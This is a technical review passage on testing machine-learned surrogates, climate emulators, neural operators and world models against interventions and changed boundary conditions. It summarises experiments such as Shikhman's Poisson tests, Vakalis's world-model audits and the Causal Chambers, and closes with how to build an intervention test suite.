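Here ι is an intervention drawn from a distribution η, which reflects how much users care about each intervention. P_ι is the distribution of the simulator's outcomes under ι, and τ reduces these outcomes to the totals of interest, such as the number of people infected. Q is the surrogate's predicted distribution of the same totals. The map ω, which can also be learned during training, translates each intervention into the surrogate's terms, since its settings may not mean the same as the simulator's. The divergence d measures how far apart the two distributions of totals are. If the average divergence is zero, the surrogate reproduces the simulator's distribution of totals under essentially every intervention that η covers.

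Dyer and colleagues simulated an epidemic on a grid of people who are susceptible, infected or recovered, and who infect their neighbors. A lockdown reduces the chance of infection to zero for a few time steps. They built three surrogates for the simulation: a standard set of epidemic equations, a recurrent neural network (which carries information forward from step to step), and a combination in which the network corrects the equations. They trained one version of each with lockdowns in the training data and one without. Both training sets varied the infection rate, the recovery rate and the initial number of infections, so the set without lockdowns lacked only changes during an epidemic.

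| Surrogate | Trained with lockdowns | Error, test with lockdowns | Error, test without lockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | Yes | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Equations | No | 2.24 | 0.44 |
| Network | Yes | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Network | No | 4.94 | 0.30 |
| Equations and network | Yes | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Equations and network | No | 1.85 | 0.25 |

The errors are mean squared errors, and the lockdown test also includes some epidemics without a lockdown. When the training data contained no lockdowns, the pure network was the second-best surrogate on undisturbed epidemics and by far the worst on the lockdown test. Training on lockdowns made all three surrogates worse on undisturbed epidemics. The error rose only slightly for the two surrogates with a network, but it quadrupled for the equations alone, presumably because they were too rigid to fit both cases.

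These errors could have misled a policymaker. In the simulator, any lockdown leads to fewer infections than no lockdown. In one example, the combined surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. The network trained without lockdowns never ranked "no lockdown" as the worst policy in five training runs, and ranked it best in one. No surrogate trained with lockdowns ranked it best, although the equations trained with lockdowns did not rank it worst in two of five runs.

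The training objective is an average over interventions, so a low value limits how common large errors are but does not rule out a large error on a single intervention. If the average divergence is 0.1, at most 10% of interventions, weighted by η, can have a divergence of 1 or more. A rare emergency measure may fall within that 10%, and the bound does not cover interventions left out of η.

### What the simulator gets wrong, and what it costs

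An emulator trained this way inherits the simulator's errors. SHiELD's atmosphere, for instance, gains about 1.13 watts per square meter of energy from no identified source. Clark and colleagues deliberately keep this surplus in their constraint because they aim to imitate SHiELD. Beucler and colleagues stress that agreement with held-out simulations shows that an emulator matches the reference model, not that it matches the Earth. Physics-based climate models also disagree about how much the planet warms when CO2 rises, so emulators of two such models could each pass every test against their own simulator and still predict different amounts of warming.

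Training on ERA5 gives smaller errors in today's climate but brings back the correlation between sea temperature and CO2. Mahesh and colleagues propose that any emulator design should show correct responses when trained on a simulator, where the right answer is known, before anyone trains it on ERA5 to study climate change. This test can reveal a faulty design, as it did with ACE's rainfall, but passing it does not show that the design will learn the right effects from ERA5, where the causes are harder to separate.

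The extra simulations for ACE took little computing time by the standards of climate science. Beucler and colleagues report that ACE2 runs about 130 times as fast as SHiELD at a similar resolution and uses about 1/700 as much energy per simulated year. ACE2 simulates 1,500 years a day, so SHiELD simulates roughly 12, and the 45 years of random-CO2 runs would take about four days if run one after another. The new emulator is larger than ACE2 and simulates about 775 years a day on a single graphics processor. The epidemic surrogates were only about three times as fast as their simulator, so they must be used for many more policy experiments before they save more computing time than their training required. Full climate models with a circulating ocean need much more computation than SHiELD. Clark and colleagues do not yet know whether a learned ocean would need its own decoupled training data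 or only correct energy flows from the atmosphere.

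## Do learned equation solvers carry over to new boundary conditions?

Users supply sea surface temperature to ACE as a boundary condition, and some versions of ACE responded wrongly to it because it had always changed together with CO2. A single equation whose boundary data vary independently of its other inputs is a simpler test case. Even then, a learned solver can be accurate for the kind of boundary data it was trained on and very inaccurate for other kinds.

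### Why an equation needs its boundary

The heated room had a single temperature, but a wall has a different temperature at every depth. A partial differential equation describes how such a quantity varies across space, and often over time as well. Once the temperatures in a uniform material have settled, they obey the Poisson equation

−Δu = f

where u is the temperature at each point, f (the "forcing") is the heat released there, in suitable units, and Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u in each direction.

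In a wall with no internal heat source, f is zero, and any straight line u = p + qx solves the equation, where x runs from 0 at the inner surface to 1 at the outer one. If we hold the inner surface at 20 °C and the outer one at 0 °C, the only solution is u = 20 − 20x. If we insulate the outer surface instead, no heat flows and the whole wall settles at 20 °C. The middle of the wall is at 10 °C in the first case and 20 °C in the second, although the equation is the same.

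In a heat problem, a fixed-value (Dirichlet) condition sets the temperature of a surface, and a fixed-flux (Neumann) condition sets the heat flow through it. *Guiding continuous operator learning through Physics-based boundary constraints* (Saad, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rod with an insulator at one end and a heater of known output at the other. Fluxes alone do not determine a steady temperature, because making everything 5 degrees warmer changes no heat flow. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) resolves the same ambiguity on a domain without a boundary by requiring the solution to average zero.

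A neural operator is a network that takes functions as input, such as the forcing and the boundary data, and returns the solution as another function. Researchers usually train it on examples from a numerical solver, after which it can solve a new case in a single pass. In *Imposing Boundary Conditions on Neural Operators via Learned Function Extensions* (Mousavi, Mishra and De Lorenzis, 2026), the networks ran roughly 20,000 times as fast as a conventional solver of similar accuracy on a problem about deformed rubber.

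### One equation, two kinds of boundary data

In *One Operator to Rule Them All?*, Shikhman (2026) trained Fourier neural operators to solve the Poisson equation on a square. Fourier neural operators are a common design that works on the spatial frequencies of its inputs. The left and bottom edges of the square had fixed values, and the right and top edges had fixed fluxes. Shikhman drew smooth random boundary functions from two distributions. In distribution A, the fixed values and the fluxes both averaged zero. In distribution B, the fixed values averaged 0.6 and the fluxes averaged 0.2, and the fluxes also varied more. The forcing always came from the same distribution. The table gives the typical error size divided by the typical solution size.

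| Network | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 0.078 | 0.489 |
| Trained on B | 0.601 | 0.102 |
| Trained on A without boundary inputs | 0.999 | 1.001 |

The error was about six times higher on new boundary data in both directions. The network without boundary inputs did no better than predicting zero everywhere. Training on squared error pushes such a network toward the average solution for each forcing over the boundary data in the training set. Because the equation is linear and the boundary data in A average zero, this average is the solution with zero boundary data. An error near 1 implies that the forcing contributed very little to these solutions compared with the boundary.

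In further tests, the error grew smoothly as Shikhman shifted the fixed values up or down by as much as 1. It also grew when the boundary functions varied more rapidly than in training.

The experiment used one random seed and only 2,500 training steps, so the exact numbers could change considerably in another run. The Poisson equation is also a demanding case. Mousavi and colleagues point out that the solution of a steady-state problem like this one depends at every point on the entire boundary, whereas in a time-dependent problem, a change at the boundary mainly affects nearby points over a short time.

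### A check that needs no solver

In Shikhman's problem, we know the exact effect of one intervention without solving the equation. Suppose u is the solution, and we add a constant c to all the fixed values on the left and bottom edges. The function u + c matches the new values, and its derivatives are the same as those of u, so it still satisfies the equation and the flux conditions. Because the problem has only one solution, the true effect is c at every point, whatever the forcing. To test a network, we run it with and without the extra c, subtract the outputs, and measure how far the difference is from c.

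We can run a similar check with fluxes. If we add a constant a to the flux on the right edge and ax to the fixed values along the bottom, where x is the distance from the left edge, the solution must rise by ax.

A network can pass such checks and still be wrong. For example, a network that ignored the forcing and returned the average of the fixed values would pass the constant-shift check. Whether that check is valid also depends on the equation. If a wall loses heat to the air, we have to warm the air by c as well, and if the wall's conductivity depends on temperature, even the true solution fails the check.

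We can apply the same check to the solver that produced the training data. Shikhman used Jacobi iteration, which repeatedly replaces the value at each grid point with the average of its four neighbors plus a term for the forcing, so changes at the boundary spread slowly. Shikhman ran 220 rounds for the training data and 320 for the test data. On the 64 × 64 grid, if the iteration starts from zero, adding c to the boundary values raises the center of the square by only about 2% of c after 320 rounds. Unless the iteration started close to the answer, the reference solutions were therefore far from the true ones in the interior. The networks still failed to carry over from one boundary distribution to the other, but networks trained on accurate solutions might have different errors.

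### Does training leave the answer open?

Shikhman argues that such failures follow from how the networks learn. The training loss is the same for networks that differ only on boundary data outside the training set, as in Khanzadeh and colleagues' theorem about unseen combinations of causes. A larger network, or more data from the same distribution, does not change this.

The argument is correct for a model that can represent any function, but a model's structure can rule out most of the alternatives. In the wall without a heat source, the temperature at depth x is

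u(x) = (1 − x)g₀ + x g₁

where g₀ and g₁ are the surface temperatures. If a model has to be linear in g₀ and g₁, two walls with different enough surface temperatures determine it completely. It could learn from surfaces between 0 and 10 °C and still be right at 100 °C.

We could also build the constant-shift rule into Shikhman's networks. Let m be the average of the fixed values g in a given case, h the fluxes and N a network. The model

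û = m + N(f, g − m, h)

passes the constant-shift check exactly for every c. It would remove the difference of 0.6 between the average fixed values of A and B, though not the difference in the fluxes.

Yoo, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Green's Functions*, build in linearity for objects of any shape. For a linear equation with fixed values g on the boundary, the solution has the form

u(x) = ∫ G(x, y) f(y) dy + ∫ P(x, y) g(y) dy

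with the second integral taken over the boundary. G, called the Green's function, is the response at x to a point source at y, and P follows from it. Both depend on the shape of the object but not on f or g. Yoo and colleagues' network therefore receives only the shape and predicts the ingredients of this formula, which then gives the solution for any forcing and boundary values. In tests on the settled temperatures of mechanical parts, its error was on average 13.9% lower than that of Transolver, a neural operator with the same backbone that takes the forcing and boundary values as inputs.

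This gain is modest, and the model can still get G wrong for an unfamiliar shape. But its errors are easier to anticipate. If adding 1 to the fixed values produces an error of 0.05 at some point, adding 10 produces an error of 0.5 there. *Neural Operator* (2021) reports a similar benefit for the one-dimensional Poisson equation, where a network structured as a Green's function also worked for kinds of forcing absent from its training data.

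Built-in structure constrains only the aspects of a model's behavior that it covers. Dong and Cheng's solver can only rescale each spatial frequency of the forcing by a learned factor. When they tested it on forcing with higher frequencies than in training, its error rose with the amount of high-frequency forcing (correlation 0.94), because the training data had not determined the factors for those frequencies. Nonlinear equations, such as those of fluid flow, have no Green's function of this kind.

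### Accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide

In a larger study, *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, Shikhman (2026) avoided the single-seed problem by training three network designs on each of five equations with 50 seeds per pair, for 750 models in total. The designs were the Fourier neural operator (FNO); a DeepONet-style model, which processes the input function and the output location separately; and a convolutional neural operator (CNO), which combines local patterns at several scales. The table shows how many times larger the error became under the worst of several changes of each type, averaged over seeds.

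| Equation and change | FNO | DeepONet-style | CNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, new boundary data | 1.50 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Poisson, slightly perturbed inputs | 11.20 | 1.55 | 1.06 |
| Black–Scholes, new payoff | 6.31 | 2.34 | 12.24 |
| Navier–Stokes, longer forecast | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.14 |

The FNO was the most accurate design on familiar data for all five equations, but the least robust on the Poisson equation. The Black–Scholes equation gives the price of a financial option, and the payoff on the option's final day acts as a boundary condition in time. The DeepONet-style model had the largest error on familiar Black–Scholes data but was the most robust when the payoff changed.

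These ratios favor models that were inaccurate to begin with. A model whose error rises from 0.02 to 0.03 has a ratio of 1.5 but is still far more accurate than one whose error rises from 0.30 to 0.31. The CNO had the best ratios on Poisson but also the largest error on familiar Poisson data. New boundary data increased error much less here than in the experiment with distributions A and B, so the increase depends on how the boundary data change and how the networks are trained. It can also depend on the random seed. For the CNO on the new payoffs, the standard deviation across seeds was 7.8, so a single run could have given a very different result.

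### Boundary-aware solvers

One remedy is to make the output satisfy the boundary condition exactly. Saad and colleagues found that an FNO trained on the heated rod still predicted heat flowing through the insulator. They altered the network's internal calculations so that its output always meets the condition, which reduced the error over the whole domain by a factor of 2 to 20. But Mousavi and colleagues call the gain marginal and suspect that the test problems depended little on their boundaries. Both assessments can be right if the errors were already small before the correction. In one test, the corrected network had a relative error of 0.000084.

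A prediction can be correct at the boundary and still wrong in the interior. For the wall with surfaces at 20 and 0 °C, the profile 20 − 20x + 10 sin(πx) has the right temperature at both surfaces but is 10 degrees too warm in the middle.

Many neural operators expect an input value at every point of the domain, but boundary data exist only at the edge. The simplest solution is to fill the interior with zeros. Mousavi and colleagues instead train a second network, the extender, to spread the boundary information across the domain. *A Learning-based Domain Decomposition Method* (2025) does this with a kernel that gives more weight to nearby boundary points.

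Mousavi and colleagues created 18 datasets in which only the boundary data varied, except in one configuration that also varied the source. The boundary had up to eight segments of random size and position, some with fixed values and others with fixed fluxes or a mixture of the two. On the nine elastic-material datasets, using the extender instead of filling in zeros reduced one neural operator's average error from 30.6% to 11.0%. A second operator already performed well with zeros, and its error fell by only 1.4 percentage points. On the simpler Poisson problems, zeros often worked nearly as well as the extender. An earlier boundary-aware method, *BENO* (2024), had much larger errors on the new Poisson datasets, although its errors were typically below 1% in its original tests.

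Those results mostly concern new samples of familiar kinds of boundary data. To test adaptation, Mousavi and colleagues trained an extender on Poisson problems with only fixed boundary values, then fine-tuned it on 512 solved examples that also included boundary fluxes. Its error was 4.7 percentage points lower than without the earlier training. Training first on a linear elastic material reduced the error for a nonlinear one from 67% to 23%. Like LEADS and CoDA, this adaptation requires solved examples of the new case.

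Putting the equation itself into the loss removes that requirement. A physics-informed neural operator is penalized by the residual, the amount by which its output fails to satisfy the equation, so it can train on any boundary data its developers can write down. The loss or the network's design must also account for the boundary, since every straight line satisfies the wall's equation perfectly. *Enforcing boundary conditions for physics-informed neural operators* (2025) compares penalties for boundary errors with designs that rule such errors out. For the wall, one such design is

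u = 20 − 20x + x(1 − x)N(x)

which has the right surface temperatures whatever the network N returns. When a new case arises, engineers can continue training on that case alone until the residual is small. This takes longer than a single pass and gives up some of the speed that made the neural operator attractive.

### An ocean from 6,000 years ago

In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) tested an emulator of the global ocean under new boundary conditions. The emulator predicts temperature and salinity at all depths one month ahead from the ocean's current state, the surface heat flux and wind stress, and the incoming sunlight. They trained it on about 290 years of a simulated preindustrial climate, then gave it surface conditions from the same climate model's simulation of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when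 a different orbit changed the strength and timing of the seasons. They compared its predictions with the ocean in that simulation.

They chose this mild change deliberately. In every region, at most 0.01% of the mid-Holocene temperatures and salinities lay outside the range of the training climate, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation of CO2-driven warming. Because so few values were unfamiliar, large errors would suggest that the emulator had learned the ocean's response poorly.

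The emulator reproduced the pattern of seasonal temperature changes in the upper 500 meters of the Pacific with a correlation of 0.87, but only 66% of their strength. A network of the same design given the surface conditions but not the state of the ocean had a correlation of only 0.27, so the emulator had learned something about the ocean's own dynamics.

To test predictions of changes in average temperature, Subel and Zanna ran the emulator from the same starting states under both climates. In the upper 1,000 meters, the correlation between the predicted and true changes was 0.64 in the tropical Pacific, 0.44 in the Pacific as a whole, and only 0.03 in the Atlantic. On a global map of the layer between 200 and 1,000 meters, it was 0.01. The emulator did not reproduce the slow cooling of the deeper ocean. Its successes near the surface are also somewhat weaker evidence of skill, because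 the heat flux it received came from a simulation in which the ocean had already responded, and so contained information about the change it was meant to predict.

Ordinary test error did not predict these results. Versions saved at different points in training had similar errors on the preindustrial climate but differed widely in how well they reproduced the mid-Holocene changes. Late in training, the average correlation in the Pacific fell to 0.21 in one training run and 0.12 in another. Subel and Zanna therefore used the mid-Holocene results to choose which version to report, and they reported an early one instead of the one with the lowest loss.

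## How is a model tested against interventions on the real or simulated system?

To test a model's response to an intervention, we have to change something in the real system or a trusted simulator, make the same change in the model, and compare the results. Subel and Zanna note that such tests are not yet standard for climate emulators.

### Effects instead of states

Suppose a room would stay at 20 °C if the valve were left alone, and opening the valve raises the temperature to 20.3 °C within a few minutes. A model correctly predicts 20 °C without the change but predicts 19.8 °C with the valve opened. That second prediction is only 0.5 °C off, but it gets the sign of the valve's effect wrong, since the predicted effect is −0.2 °C and the true effect is +0.3 °C. A forecast of no change would have been closer, with an error of 0.3 °C.

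Scores based on states hide such errors because most of the state does not depend on the action. If the test rooms range from 10 to 30 °C, a model that repeats the current temperature explains nearly all the variation a few minutes later. To score effects, we run the system and the model twice from the same start, with different actions, and compare the differences. With Δ for the true effect and Δ̂ for the predicted one, a suitable score is

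1 − Σ(Δ̂ − Δ)² / ΣΔ²

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts no effect scores 0. The valve example gives 1 − 0.25/0.09, or about −1.8. The constant-shift check for equation solvers also scored a predicted effect. In that case the true effect followed from the equation, but for most systems someone has to measure it.

### Three checks on a world model

Many world models do not predict temperatures or speeds directly. They predict an internal state, a list of numbers with no obvious meaning, so a wrong answer may come from the prediction or from the way we read it. Vakalis, in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, separates these possibilities with three checks:

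1. Can the quantity of interest be read from the internal state? Vakalis fits a linear readout to internal states computed from real observations, then tests it on new observations.
2. Is the real effect measurable? Vakalis carries out different actions from the same start in the environment and tests whether the readout can detect the difference between the real outcomes.
3. Does the model reproduce the effect? The model receives the same start and actions and predicts several steps ahead without further observations. The same readout then translates its predictions.

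If either of the first two checks fails, the audit is inconclusive about the model's predictions. If both pass, Vakalis compares the predicted effects with two baselines. One is a forecast of no effect. The other, called the oracle, applies the readout to the real outcome, so its errors come only from the readout. Any error beyond the oracle's must come from the model's predictions or from how the readout handles them.

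The main test measured how well models predicted the effect of different joint commands on the torso speed of Cheetah, a simulated running robot, five steps later. Vakalis tested three trained versions of LeWorldModel, which learns from video without rewards, and five of PreJEPA, which predicts features computed by a fixed image network. Another test used Finger Spin, in which a simulated finger spins an object. The table gives R² scores, where 1 is perfect and a negative score for predicted effects means the model did worse than if it had predicted no effect.

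| Task and model | Current value | Real effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

On Cheetah, LeWorldModel's predictions responded to the actions. The predicted change in its whole internal state pointed in roughly the right direction, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89 (1 means exactly the same direction). But the part of the change that the readout converts to speed was almost unrelated to the real effect, and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. This is enough to explain the scores, because when predicted effects are uncorrelated with the real ones and g times as large, the formula above gives −g², or −2.9 for g = 1.7 and −6.8 for g = 2.6.

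PreJEPA made a different error by predicting hardly any effect, which gives a score near zero. All five versions did worse than the oracle. The three versions of LeWorldModel on Finger Spin differed only in their random seeds. All three also did worse than the oracle, but only one did worse than predicting no effect.

The Cheetah result is weakened by its readout, which recovered only a small part of the real effect even from real outcomes. The readout was also fitted to real states, so it may misread predicted ones. The Finger Spin test is more convincing on the first point because its readout captured most of the real effect. The results cover two simulated tasks, one quantity in each, and predictions five steps ahead. They don't show that a planner using these models would choose badly.

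### Warning signs that developers already have

Developers often judge a world model by how well it predicts reward. Vakalis compared this with operator error, the error in predicted outcomes such as speeds and joint positions. Unlike the three-part audit, operator error doesn't subtract the outcome of a second action. The comparison used five sizes of TD-MPC2, a world model trained with rewards, on the Cheetah task.

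Across five related models on one task, the return (the total reward an agent collected by planning with the model) fell as operator error rose. The rank correlation was −0.90, meaning the order was perfectly reversed except for one swapped pair of neighbors. The error in predicted reward stayed between 0.03 and 0.09 for all five. The largest model, with 317 million parameters, was among the best at predicting reward but had the largest operator error, and its return collapsed. A developer who checked only reward prediction would have missed this problem. These results cannot establish a general law or show that operator error caused the low returns.

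Low operator error also doesn't show that a model predicts the effects of interventions accurately. LeWorldModel had less than half the operator error of a TD-MPC2 model trained on Cheetah alone, yet its predicted effects were less accurate than predicting no effect. One plausible reason is that a running robot keeps moving in much the same way whatever the next command, so a model can predict most of the outcome without capturing the command's effect.

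Disagreement between several versions of a model is another possible warning sign. Among the five PreJEPA versions, disagreement tracked prediction error fairly well for actions like those of a trained controller (rank correlation 0.68). For random actions the correlation was 0.03, so disagreement was not a useful warning sign for unfamiliar interventions.

### Small pushes and average responses

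Nobody can test a model against every possible intervention, so Falasca (2026), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, proposes testing how it responds to brief, small disturbances. These responses can be combined to predict the response to any other small disturbance.

The procedure starts with a long, undisturbed run, from which we draw many starting states. From each one, we run the model twice, once unchanged and once with variable j raised by a small amount Δⱼ. Falasca uses 1% of the variable's standard deviation. The average response of variable k after time t is then

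Rₖⱼ(t) = [⟨xₖ(t)⟩ₚ − ⟨xₖ(t)⟩] / Δⱼ

where the angle brackets are averages over all starting states and p marks the pushed runs. The full set of these responses is the response operator. For a small disturbance f that varies over time, the change in the average is

δ⟨xₖ(t)⟩ = Σⱼ ∫₀ᵗ Rₖⱼ(τ) fⱼ(t − τ) dτ

In the heated room with the valve fixed by hand, extra warmth fades with a response time of three hours, so R(t) = e^(−t/3). Opening the valve by a further 0.1 adds a steady 1 degree an hour. Integrating the response to this heating gives a warming of 3(1 − e^(−t/3)) degrees after t hours, the same curve as in the first section. If a model had a response time of two hours instead of three, it would predict a final warming of 2 degrees instead of 3. We could find this error by nudging the temperature, without touching the valve.

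The response after one short time step also reveals the arrows of the causal graph, because a push to one variable has by then changed only the variables it directly affects. The others respond later or not at all. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow quickly, so a single pair of runs provides little information. Falasca therefore averaged over 100,000 to a million starting states, which is practical only for fast models.

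### Why the variance matters

A model can get the average response right and still be wrong about the risks. Falasca demonstrated this with a system of three interacting variables whose equations resemble those of atmospheric flow. A linear model with constant noise reproduced the average responses fairly well but predicted no change in variance. In such a model, a push shifts every run by the same amount, so the spread between runs cannot change. A neural network trained on all three variables reproduced the responses in both the average and the variance.

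Falasca then hid the two faster variables and trained networks on the slow one alone. Two networks had the same average dynamics, but one had constant noise and the other had state-dependent noise. Their average responses looked the same, but only the network with state-dependent noise predicted a substantial change in variance. Its prediction came close to the true response after Falasca averaged the training data over ten time steps.

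Wind can produce the same problem in the room. A gust briefly increases heat loss, and the increase is larger when the room is much warmer than the air outside. Raising the room's temperature therefore makes it fluctuate more. A model with constant noise could predict the right average but underestimate how often the room gets too cold for something stored there.

When no experiment is possible, researchers can use the fluctuation–dissipation theorem to estimate response operators from records of the undisturbed system. This works only if the recorded variables include everything that affects the system's next state, which is rarely true of climate observations.

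### Warming the sea one patch at a time

Climate scientists use a similar test to study how the pattern of ocean warming affects how much energy Earth gains or loses. Warming the western tropical Pacific stabilizes the air elsewhere, which increases low cloud, so Earth reflects more sunlight. Warming the eastern Pacific breaks up low cloud, so Earth reflects less. A model therefore has to get the location of warming right as well as its average size.

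In *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025) tested ACE2-ERA5, the version of the ACE2 climate emulator trained on reconstructed past weather. They divided the ocean into 109 overlapping patches and warmed or cooled one patch at a time by up to 2 K. They ran each simulation for 12 years and compared the energy balance in the last ten with that of an undisturbed run.

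The resulting map showed the expected contrast between the western and eastern Pacific, although local responses were weaker than in five physics-based models. Van Loon and colleagues then multiplied the response to each patch by the observed temperature change there and added up the results. Warming should have made Earth lose more energy to space, but the sum showed no such trend.

The failure could have several causes. ERA5 has the wrong trend in the energy balance, and the emulator did not fully reproduce ERA5's yearly variations. The method also assumes that effects add up and that cooling is the reverse of warming. When Van Loon and colleagues used only patches warmed by 4 K, the reconstruction looked more realistic. An older version of ACE produced an implausible map, but its reconstruction was similar to those of the physics-based models, perhaps because its errors canceled. A correct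 total is therefore weak evidence that the individual effects are right.

Nobody knows the true map for the real Earth, so in *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions*, Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (2025) used a case where they could compute the right answer. They trained ACE2 on a simulation of 1970 to 2020 by EAMv3, a physics-based atmosphere model, and ran the same patch experiments in both models. CO2 stayed constant in the training data, so its effect could not be confused with that of the sea.

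A model can also predict states poorly but predict the effects of interventions well. In Wu and colleagues' undisturbed runs, the emulator's global energy balance was off by 1.8 watts per square meter. After subtracting the undisturbed run, they found a significant error, of 0.4 watts, in the average effect for only one of the three patches they examined closely.

The full map was harder to reproduce. Its correlation with the EAMv3 map was 0.53, and the largest errors were in the northeastern tropical Pacific. Some of the disagreement comes from chance, because a 2 K patch warms the ocean as a whole by only about 0.016 K. The energy balance varies by about 0.2 watts from year to year, so the difference between a ten-year warm run and a ten-year cold run has an uncertainty of 0.2 × √(2/10), or 0.09 watts. Dividing by the 0.032 K between the two runs gives an uncertainty of about 3 watts per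 kelvin. For the difference between the two models' maps, the uncertainty is about 4 watts per kelvin, so Wu and colleagues counted only differences above 8 as significant, and many patches exceeded that threshold.

The new emulator reproduced the historical trend, which ACE2-ERA5 had missed. It ran about 100 times as fast as EAMv3, but Wu and colleagues do not yet recommend it as a replacement for these experiments. They suspect that 51 years of history contain too few sea temperature patterns. Training on the patch runs might help, but could require as much simulation as running the whole experiment in EAMv3.

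### Physical devices with known causes

Intervening on a simulator shows exactly how the simulator responds, but real instruments have noise and quirks that simulators often lack. For this reason, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built two computer-controlled physical devices. One is a wind tunnel with two fans, a hatch and several barometers. The other is a light tunnel with a colored light source, two rotating polarizers, light sensors and a camera. A computer can set 21 of the wind tunnel's variables and 32 of the light tunnel's, and can collect millions of measurements a day.

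The researchers drew a causal graph for each device from physics and checked it with randomized experiments. A missing arrow is less certain than a drawn one, because an effect may be too weak to detect. Outside air pressure, which isn't one of the controls, affects all the barometers. In one configuration, a controller adjusts the fans to keep the pressure constant, which gives researchers real closed-loop data with a known answer.

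In one experiment, several linear regressions were used to predict a light sensor's reading. A regression on the three color settings, which are direct causes of the reading, was the most stable across interventions. Adding other variables improved predictions on data like the training data but made them worse when an intervention affected those variables. In the wind tunnel, a neural network that estimated the hatch position from pressure curves could fail after a small change in how a barometer averaged its readings, even though the physics of the air flow had not changed.

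The chambers can also be used to test whether a method credits the wrong variable. *FADO* (2026) describes an infrared sensor in the light tunnel whose readings have a correlation of 0.90 with the outcome. Changing the sensor's reading would not change the outcome, so its true effect is zero. A popular tool for ranking a model's inputs put this sensor first, while an adjustment based on the published causal graph gave it little weight.

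A model can correctly predict the direction of an intervention's effect but get its size wrong. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) tested forecasting models pretrained on large collections of time series. In the wind tunnel, their predicted response to the intake fan was 0.2 to 0.5 times the true effect. In the light tunnel, their predicted response to the red light was 0.6 to 0.8 times the true effect. Further training raised these figures to about 0.7 in the wind tunnel, which was still too small, and to 1.6 to 2.1 in the light tunnel, which was too large.

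### A sanity check on learned causes

Causal representation learning aims to discover causal variables in raw data such as images. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three such methods on data from the light tunnel. The methods had to recover five settings: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarizers. The researchers also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel to help explain any failures.

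A contrastive method, which compares data from different interventions, scored 0.89 out of 1 at recovering the settings from simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones. Its five training runs on the real images produced very different causal graphs. The main difference between the two datasets was noise, including a rapid flicker of the light source, so the method appears very sensitive to noise.

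A method for finding causes shared by different sets of measurements recovered the colors but not the angles. This was surprising, because one of those sets came from a sensor that measured the angle almost directly. A network of the same design could read the angles from the images when trained with the correct answers, so the images contained the necessary information. The remaining method, CITRIS, learns from sequences in which the target of each intervention is known. It failed on both real and simulated data, so noise alone cannot explain its failure.

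The researchers stress that a method that cannot handle five settings in a controlled box will probably struggle in a factory, but success in the box would not guarantee success elsewhere. The computer also chose how the five settings depended on one another, so the test covered only how real instruments turn causes into measurements, not whether a model could predict the effect of a new action.

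### Weakening one mechanism at a time

The tests so far change a variable. Another kind changes a mechanism gradually and records when a model stops being reliable. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, did this for classifiers by fitting a structural causal model to data and altering one coefficient β at a time:

β′ = (1 + δ)β

Setting δ = −0.35 weakens the causal link by 35%. Researchers then generate new data from the altered causal model and score the unchanged classifier on it. The breaking point is the smallest change that pushes the score below a chosen limit.

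Their example was a classifier that used a survey of technology workers' mental health to predict whether a person had sought treatment. It relied heavily on whether mental health problems interfered with the person's work. The researchers weakened the link between this interference and seeking treatment, as if people had begun to treat themselves instead. They required a precision of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the people the classifier flagged had sought treatment.

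The breaking point was about −0.35, with a 95% interval from −0.44 to −0.21 over 50 repetitions. Standard monitors for changes in the data did not reliably detect the shift, because it changed the relationship between the inputs and treatment but not the distribution of the inputs. The breaking point is only as trustworthy as the study's assumptions: an algorithm inferred the causal graph from the survey, and the mechanisms were linear or logistic. The study also evaluated predictions rather than the effects of actions.

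Engineers can also test how far a physical system can change before a model's predictions of an intervention's effects miss by more than a set tolerance. For example, a model might assume that a room's radiator works at full output, while trapped air gradually weakens it. If the model predicts that opening the valve by 0.1 will eventually warm the room by 3 degrees, a tolerance of half a degree allows the radiator to lose about 17% of its output. Opening the valve by 0.3 should warm the room by 9 degrees, so the same tolerance is exceeded at a loss of about 6%. A breaking point therefore applies only to the interventions used to find it.

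### How to build an intervention suite

An intervention suite is a fixed collection of such tests. The first step is to write down the outcome, the time at which to measure it, the starting states and the permitted interventions before evaluating any model. Otherwise developers may be tempted to choose tests on which their model does well.

The table shows a small test suite for the heated room. It is 5 °C outside, the valve is fixed at 0.5, and the room and the thermostat's setpoint are both at 20 °C.

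| Intervention | True effect after three hours | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Valve to 0.6 | +1.9 °C | Small change |
| Valve to 0.4 | −1.9 °C | Opposite direction |
| Valve to 0.8 | +5.7 °C | Larger change |
| Outside falls to 0 °C | −3.2 °C | New boundary condition |
| Valve to 0.8 and outside to 0 °C | +2.5 °C | Combination absent from training |
| Setpoint to 23 °C | 0 °C | No effect while the valve is fixed |

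The test in the last row identifies models that have learned to copy the setpoint. Decoy sensors serve the same purpose in the Causal Chambers. These cases need a tolerance in degrees, because a ratio of predicted to true effect is meaningless when the true effect is zero.

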